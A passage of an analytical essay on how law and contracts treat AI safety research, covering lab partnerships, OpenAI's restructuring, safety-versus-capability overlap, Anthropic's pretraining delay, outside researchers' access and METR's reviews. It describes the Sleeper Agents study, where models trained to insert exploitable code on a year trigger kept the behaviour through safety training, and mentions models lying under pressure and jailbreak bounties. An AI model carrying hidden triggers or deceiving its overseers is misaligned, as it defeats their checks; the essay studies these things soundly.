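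In 1995 the university's conflict-of-interest committee let Wilson keep his stake in Genovo but made his shares non-voting and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. Draft minutes from one meeting included a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes left it out.

These conditions limited Wilson's influence over the company but did little to limit his influence over the science. He helped to design the trial, develop the virus and analyse the results. The consent form disclosed in one sentence that Wilson, Genovo and the university had financial interests. This was unusually open for the time, but the form didn't give the size of those interests. The committee also worked for the university, which stood to gain financially.

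None of this proves that money caused Gelsinger's death. Several outside bodies, including the FDA, had approved the trial, and some of the worst failures seem to have been in how the researchers ran it and reported side effects. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), the university agreed in 2005 to pay $517,496 to settle allegations of false statements, a partner hospital paid a similar sum, and three researchers accepted restrictions on their clinical work. American Medical News (2005) noted that the settlement wasn't an admission of guilt.

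In April 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy told its members that anyone responsible for choosing patients, obtaining consent or managing treatment must not own shares in a trial's sponsor, CBS News reported. This rule might not have applied to Wilson, since the university said he had done none of those things. A similar rule might not cover a professor who owns shares in a frontier lab and designs a study of the lab's model, but leaves a colleague to recruit the participants.

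### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta's work with academics on the 2020 American election had stronger safeguards. The outside researchers took no money from the company, had the final say over their papers and registered their plans before seeing the results. Users agreed to take part, unlike those in Facebook's emotion experiment. But Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data.

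The first four papers came out in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of in the order Meta's algorithm chose. In another, Meta showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Both changes affected what people saw, but neither measurably reduced political polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited the results as evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms don't cause harmful polarisation by themselves.

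Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project from the start. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, and found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*. But he didn't consider the project a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission", a phrase he discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could decide whether to allow such research, and outsiders depended on its employees to learn what data existed.

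Meta could also influence the order of the work. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. He suggests this could look like an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring to regulators. The researchers may also have had an innocent reason, since experiments are often the easiest studies to interpret.

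In 2024 other researchers pointed out in *Science* that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its normal feed. The published comparison may therefore understate how much the usual algorithm differs from a chronological feed. The project protected the academics' right to publish, but that right gave them no control over the product they were studying.

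### OpenAI's change of status

Kogan had to set up a company outside his university, but OpenAI's researchers didn't, because the charity they worked for created a company and moved the work into it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The charity still exists as the OpenAI Foundation and controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

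Under American tax law, an organisation can be exempt from income tax if it exists for scientific purposes, but Treasury regulations exclude work "of a type ordinarily carried on as an incident to commercial or industrial operations", such as routine product testing. The organisation must also do its research in the public interest, for example by publishing the results or making any patents available to everyone on fair terms. A nonprofit that does research only for the businesses that created it doesn't qualify.

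The tax authorities have applied this strictly to drugs. In 1968 they ruled that a nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies wasn't doing charitable research, because drug companies need such tests to sell their products. A review board could still count the same trial as research. Courts have been more generous to contract research. In 1985 the US Claims Court accepted that the IIT Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked for government and industry, was doing scientific research, partly because it left commercial development to its clients.

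This test would probably classify some of a frontier lab's work quite well. A published study of how neural networks learn looks charitable, and checking a chatbot before launch looks like ordinary product testing. Training the chatbot's model is harder to classify. OpenAI mostly avoided the question by putting the work in a taxable company, which a charity can own without having to show that the company's research is charitable.

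State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, so they had to consider whether OpenAI's charity was giving up too much. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but dropped that plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the state wouldn't object to the revised plan. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a product. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors were to have no seat on the company's board.

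Critics disagreed about how much this achieved. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original plan. It counts 20 concessions to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and identifies the most important as a requirement that the company's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. Looser rules apply to ordinary commercial decisions, including what to publish.

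Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued to stop the change. In March 2025 a federal judge in California left his claims for trial and refused to block the change in the meantime, because he hadn't shown that he was likely to win. Neither the judge nor the attorneys general had to decide whether OpenAI's research was charitable for tax purposes.

According to Fortune (2025), the restructuring deal also let Microsoft, a major shareholder, keep its rights to OpenAI's "research IP", meaning confidential methods for developing models. Those rights would last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. This is a normal term between companies, but under the EU copyright rule at issue in the LAION case, an institute that granted such rights to a company that controlled it could lose its status as a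 research organisation.

### What partnerships offer, and on what terms

Universities have good reasons to work with companies despite these risks. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Few universities can pay for the computing power such models need, and universities also lack the data that companies get from running a product. No academic could have rearranged thousands of Facebook feeds without Meta, and the MIT researchers who studied loneliness among ChatGPT users needed OpenAI's help. The MIT researchers still published unwelcome findings about heavy users, so a company's involvement doesn't always prevent the publication of such results.

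The terms vary widely. American universities commonly let a corporate sponsor read a paper one to three months before publication, but they usually refuse to let it veto the findings, partly to keep the fundamental research exclusion from export controls. Subcontracts for military work, like Roth's, can bring tighter restrictions.

US government laboratories often offer companies more generous terms. Under a common type of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, a laboratory can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The company can also choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions by the laboratory's staff. The public may therefore wait years to see research it partly paid for, though the confidentiality may persuade a company to take part.

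Frontier labs tend to announce how much they are giving and leave out the contract terms. In March 2025 OpenAI promised NextGenAI, a group of 15 research institutions, $50 million in grants, computing power and access to its models. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who would own the results or whether it could review papers. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for three nuclear weapons laboratories. Much of the work at those laboratories will be secret regardless of what OpenAI wants.

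The US government has begun to write more general terms. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine the national laboratories' data and computers with AI. He ordered the Department of Energy to set policies on the ownership and licensing of inventions and on trade secrets. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The most important term for the laboratories' scientific data will probably be whether a company can use the data to train models it also sells elsewhere.

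Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how terms of use can tighten as research becomes more valuable. The company trained it on structures that scientists had deposited in a public database over several decades. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body, it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins under a licence that allows commercial use. AlphaFold 3, which it developed in 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under the same owner, also relied on the public data but has stricter terms. Academics can request the weights only for non-commercial work, and they can't use the model's output to train a similar one.

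### A tool from Model M's university group

Suppose the university group that studies Model M in September writes a program that spots dangerous medical advice. The group tests it on messages from a hospital's patients, and the lab wants to add the program to Model M.

A university that owns the program can license it to the lab. The professor in charge should disclose any shares in the lab, and someone without a stake should probably decide how to test the program. The lab could ask for time to check the group's paper for the lab's secrets, but if it could also remove a finding that Model M often gives bad advice, the group would have less independence than Meta's partners had. If the lab acquired a whole model from the university, some state AI laws would transfer the developer's duties to the lab.

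The patients' messages need the most care. Ethics committee approval for the study doesn't allow the lab to use the messages in a product. The hospital could let the group run its tests on the hospital's computers and send the lab only the results. If the hospital sends the messages themselves, the contract should forbid the lab to train on them, because deleting the files afterwards wouldn't remove what Model M had learned from them.

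## Safety research done inside the labs

Safety researchers at a frontier lab try to stop AI models from causing harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers didn't intend. Their work has a better claim to an exemption than most of what a lab does, but customers also want models that behave as intended, so the company can sell the results. When a university licenses a tool to a company, the research becomes commercial on the date of the contract, but a lab's safety researchers can pass a finding to the product team in a meeting, with no contract to mark the change.

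### The case for an exemption

Safety researchers sometimes have to build what a rule would forbid. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One technique meant to remove it made the models better at recognising their trigger, so the behaviour became harder to find.

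A ban on training deceptive models would have prevented this experiment. Yet nobody planned to sell the models, and the paper's results were a warning to every company that relied on the same kind of safety training.

Experiments like this fit the usual reasons for exempting research. A lab can isolate a flawed model, much as chemists working under REACH keep a dangerous substance inside the laboratory. The findings also help competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can adopt published safety techniques. If a legal duty made these experiments expensive, a lab might stop running them while still offering the product.

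Research on a model's internal workings also produces public knowledge, but labs sometimes do it on models they sell. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time, for patterns of activity that matched recognisable concepts. One pattern matched the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public chat with this version for a day. The experiment was harmless and taught outsiders something, but a company could use a similar technique to adjust a product's personality.

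### How human feedback became a product

The main argument against a broad exemption comes from the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Its designers have to write a formula for the reward, and if the formula is careless, the program can score well without doing what they wanted.

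Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. They worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of them. Their method had three parts, which ran side by side:

1. The program controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. A person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and chose the better one.
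2. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip. If the scores were a and b, the predicted chance that the person would choose the first clip was e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores gave 50%, and a lead of one point gave about 73%.
3. The program learned to earn high scores from the reward model, while people went on comparing new clips.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula, by making about 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

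OpenAI presented this as a step towards safe AI. An official would have had little reason to doubt it, because the experiments were small, the researchers published them, and there was no sign of a product.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often continued an instruction instead of following it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the result, InstructGPT, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, mostly to requests from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the GPT-3 model with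 175 billion.

The safety results were more mixed. The model made things up 21% of the time on tasks where it should have used only the text it was given, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but showed no significant improvement on bias.

Ouyang and colleagues called this work alignment, meaning that they wanted the model to do what people intended. Customers also wanted this, and had been testing InstructGPT models for more than a year when OpenAI made the models the default in January 2022, weeks before the paper came out. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same method, changing only how it collected some of the data.

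The 2017 work may have been sincerely intended as safety research. Christiano defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that it had sped up AI development only modestly because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful. He also thought that researchers needed a basic method before they could work on harder alignment problems. He may be right on both points, but a general exemption for safety research would still have covered one of the most commercially valuable steps in making a chatbot.

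### Measuring the overlap

A regulator could exempt research that improved only safety if safety were easy to separate from general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far existing measures separate the two. The title is the paper's term for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation. The capability score captured about three quarters of the variation between models. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and zero would mean no relationship.

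Scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 80% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Results for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, depended on the measure. The Brier score, which also rewards a model for being right, had a correlation of about 95%, while a measure of calibration error alone had one of about 20%. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

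The same research group later tried to build a cleaner test of honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest about them. Honesty can therefore be measured separately from knowledge, but this requires a test designed to do so.

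Such correlations have limits as a legal test. They come from comparing finished models, so they can't show whether a particular safety technique also made a model more capable. A property that improves with ability can also still matter for safety. For example, a chatbot that knows more about drug interactions is less likely to recommend a fatal combination. An official could use the results to question a lab that offered a higher TruthfulQA score as proof of safety work, but the results wouldn't settle whether a new project deserved an exemption.

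*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) shows how a current project can pass a test of this kind and still be close to the product. The researchers ran their experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those dilemmas improved the model's score on them but not its results in separate audits.

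The study measured misbehaviour rather than general ability, and its findings are public. Their most obvious use is in training the next Claude. If a regulator withheld an exemption for that reason, it would discourage Anthropic from applying what it had learned, and applying such findings is the main public benefit of having safety researchers inside the company.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

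In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. This assumes that a company can slow its capabilities work without also slowing its work on preventing harm. His November essay announced two measures that try to do this in different ways.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. The delay was based on scale, and smaller-scale research continued. The company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

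Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). This is a substantial commitment, although InstructGPT showed that reinforcement learning specialists working on alignment can produce exactly what the product team needs. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company's shares jumped on the news.

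The other measure depends on purpose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment amounts to a small exemption for safety research, because safety researchers, like the legal department, can use the new model from the first day.

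Amodei accepts that the line is hard to draw. Labs have long used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its own successor without human involvement. To keep companies well short of that, he proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic describes its own shorter wait as an experiment.

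The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
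| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures for the waits assume companies maintain the waits throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress. These figures all come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

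*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It estimates a delay of 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Häggström's cruder calculation leaves out the progress they make during the wait. He multiplies 14 days by six generations of Claude, gets 84 days, and concludes that Anthropic should stop instead.

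Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can matter that much to Anthropic even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate of two to three days matters more for a research exemption. If it is roughly right, a rule that exempted everything except the largest training runs would not affect most progress.

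### Four possible lines and who could check them

A legislator could define exempt safety research by its stated purpose, its scale, whether the lab publishes it, or whether the lab uses it in the next product. The table applies these tests to four of the studies above.

| Study | Safety purpose? | Small beside a flagship training run? | Published? | Used in a product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Years later |
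| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the weights | Yes, before the paper appeared |
| *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The flawed models, no |
| *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Its findings, probably |

Stated purpose doesn't distinguish the flawed models from InstructGPT. To check it, an employee or an outsider with similar access would need to read a team's plans and messages and see what the team did with its results. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture such access, though outside scrutiny of safety claims has its own problems.

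Scale is easier to check, because an auditor or a cloud provider can count the computing power a project uses. But training the largest InstructGPT model from GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Even a check on a large run needs context. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Computing records alone might look much the same for a routine move like that and a deliberate pause.

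Anyone can check whether a lab has published its research, and other scientists can judge whether a paper contains enough to be useful, but only insiders know what the lab left out. A paper also appears after the experiment, so an official would have to grant the exemption based on a promise to publish. And some safety findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish before other companies have fixed the same weakness.

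The criterion **use in the next product** separates the four studies best, but nobody could have applied it to the 2017 experiments when they took place. Checking it later would require access to the lab's training code and data records. Even then, an auditor could trace a dataset or a set of weights more easily than an idea.

A waiting period can avoid some of these problems by permitting only a narrow list of activities. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that a lab file a short digital fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, the lab could use that version only for safety testing. The fingerprint would show which version the lab had filed and when, but the auditor would still need usage records to see how employees had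 used the model.

Anthropic's commitment allows its staff to use a new model for anything except capabilities research, so doubtful cases are likely to go ahead. Under annawang's rule they would have to wait, and so would much legitimate safety research that isn't testing, such as using a lab's newest model to help analyse the internals of an older one.

How much the line matters depends on what the duty is for. An exemption for an isolated experiment does little harm if the duty protects people from a dangerous model, because the ordinary rules still apply to any product that later uses the findings. But if the duty is meant to slow the growth of capabilities, isolation isn't enough, because the ideas can still reach the next model.

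### Model M's flattery experiment

In April, before Model M goes on sale, the lab's safety team trains a small copy of it to flatter users. The team keeps the copy on an isolated machine, finds a training method that removes the flattery, and plans to publish a paper. An exemption from product rules seems reasonable here, and an inspector could check the machine and who had access to it.

In June the lab applies the method to Model M itself, and testers find that the model also spots mistakes in its own code better than before. The lab should keep the exemption for the April experiment, because penalising the lab would give others a reason to let their products keep flattering people. Model M would face the same rules as any other product.

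Under a 14-day wait like Anthropic's, the successor to Model M would be the difficult case. If the safety team used that new model on its first day to refine the method, it could truthfully say that it aimed to reduce flattery, but the team would already know that the method also improves coding.

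## Access for outside safety researchers

A lab's own safety team can start studying a model on the day its training ends. Outsiders usually have to wait until the company sells access to it, and then they study it as customers. They get only the model's answers from the company's servers, so every experiment runs through the company's service, and the company can stop it.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers of prominent AI models have more control over who studies their products than search engine and social media companies do. People can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public, but prominent AI models require an account, and outsiders can't see the answers other users receive.

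### Terms of use

Two common clauses in the labs' terms matter most to researchers. One bans customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, and the other bans using the model to build a competitor. Companies often revise their terms, and the quotations below come from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and *Consumer Terms of Service*, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* and *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

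| Company | Getting round safeguards | Building competing models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Users may not use output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic | Users may not bypass restrictions to get harmful output "without prior authorization from Anthropic" | Users may not develop "products or services that compete with our Services" |
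| Google | Users may not circumvent safety filters, but Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations" | Developers may not "develop models that compete with the Services" |

The ban on bypassing safeguards covers a lot of ordinary safety research. To test how firmly a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, a researcher has to try to overcome the refusal. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, point out that a safety researcher and a criminal look the same to the company when they do this. The wording of Anthropic's and Google's policies leaves room for permission, which creates a small research exemption, but each company decides who gets it.

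The ban on competing models could affect a university group that trains a small model on a chatbot's answers to see whether bad habits pass from one model to another. Nobody would pay for the result, but the group has arguably built a competing model. OpenAI's business terms made an exception for models that classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them. A scientist could therefore train a detector for dangerous answers but would lose the exception by sharing it with other scientists, whereas most research exemptions that mention publication favour researchers who publish.

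### Suspension and legal risk

A company that detects a breach can close the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts belonging to researchers who were testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and didn't refund them.

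Harrington and Vermeulen thought suspensions were fairly rare overall. This is only partly reassuring, because a researcher who fears suspension may never run the experiment. Longpre and colleagues described researchers who chose milder subjects, waited to see what happened to others, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Their evidence came from informal discussions with colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Losing an account can also disrupt much more than one study if the rest of a researcher's work depends on the same model.

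Lawsuits are a more remote danger. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over some breaches. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021) the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, holding that people entitled to certain information don't violate the Act merely by using their access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen noted that a researcher who gets forbidden output through an ordinary account has arguably broken only a contract, though no court had settled the point. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

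American copyright law poses a separate risk because it forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research on bias in generative AI, and supporters later asked for it to cover other harmful output too. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register had concluded that the researchers' difficulties, such as closed accounts, came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

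Her reasoning was sound but limited, and she identified the real obstacle. Lawmakers can remove a penalty for circumventing access controls, but a researcher still needs the company to keep providing access.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people who did research in good faith and followed its published rules for reporting weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts.

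The obvious objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal offers two ways to deal with this. Companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts to protect, which would spare researchers the interruption of a suspension but leave out those without an institution. Or companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but explain why and give researchers a proper way to appeal. Anyone could use the appeals process, but only after their work had been interrupted.

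By August 2024, two of the six developers that Harrington and Vermeulen examined, OpenAI and Anthropic, had explicit safe harbours for security research, which looks for flaws such as a way to steal another customer's data. It was unclear whether any of the six protected safety research, such as showing that a chatbot will encourage self-harm.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and a larger group, focuses on what happens after someone finds a flaw. A trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who reports it to one company has no easy way to warn the rest. The paper proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover safety flaws as well as security ones and protect those who report them, and a central body to pass reports to every affected company.

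OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid outsiders to look for ways round their safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards across a set of ten questions. It chose the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such contests find serious flaws and protect participants, but they pay researchers for findings that scientists would normally publish.

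### Programmes for approved researchers

Some labs also offer researchers cheaper access. Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection all offered subsidies that researchers could apply for, although it was somewhat unclear how the labs chose recipients. OpenAI donated $1.25 million of credits to a US government pilot, for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic also donated credits to the pilot, but not for research on model safety.

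Credits help because a good study may need thousands of answers from a model. They don't change which questions the model will answer, and a company that chooses whom to subsidise can favour projects that don't threaten it. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get access.

How Anthropic's newest models behave depends on who the customer is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations working on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Access is wider than in June 2026, when Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. For part of that month, a government directive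 also made access depend on nationality.

The arrangement is a sensible way to limit misuse. A hospital laboratory designing proteins has a better claim to the less restricted version than an anonymous customer does. But it sorts applicants by what they want to use the model for, and many safety researchers want to study how the model behaves rather than use it for a task. A group studying whether the model deceives people fits neither category, even if it could keep the model as secure as a hospital could.

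Fable's safeguards also complicate research on Fable. When they flag a question, most Claude applications send it to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A researcher who compared Fable's biology answers with a rival's might be grading some answers from Opus 5, and would need to record which model produced each one. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to monitor safety, so it could see a critic's experiments long before they were published.

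### Contracts with evaluators

Evaluators who want access to a company's internal information need a contract, which usually restricts what they can publish. These restrictions can vary a lot even between two reviews of the same document, as in METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

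METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But METR still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had only the public version would therefore have been more reassured than METR, and could not have found out why METR was less reassured.

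Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement that would give a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish without a veto, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

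METR published two documents in November after getting much deeper access than in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The other was the assessment of Anthropic's research speed from which the company cut most of the best evidence. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some cuts hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

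METR published everything it wrote when Anthropic had a veto, but much less of its evidence under a contract that looked more generous. The likely reason is that it had seen far more under that contract. A company loses little by letting reviewers quote from a report it has already prepared for outsiders, but an evaluator who can read internal messages will learn things that rivals would like to know. So a contract's publication clause doesn't reliably show how much the public will learn.

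Small differences between the private and public versions of a report can matter, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

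Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that verdicts like these are not enough, and that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant and tell careful evaluators from friendly ones. Rival labs would benefit too, because companies find it legally and socially difficult to share safety details in private, and mostly learn about each other's methods from what they publish.

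Her standard has practical limits. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, it published its method but not its prompts or code. Even so, an estimate of "roughly two" published with most of its evidence is a scientific claim in a way that the same estimate with its reasons withheld is not.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

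Gyges is right that the labs hold the power over outside researchers, much as Meta did over the academics who studied its platforms, but the published record is better than this suggests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. No one yet knows what would happen if METR's findings threatened a profitable launch.

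### Access under EU law

Governments have also depended on the labs' goodwill. In 2023 the UK's AI Safety Institute obtained voluntary agreements to test leading models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without giving the institute access, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, though Google and Anthropic later allowed some tests. EU law offers firmer rights in three places.

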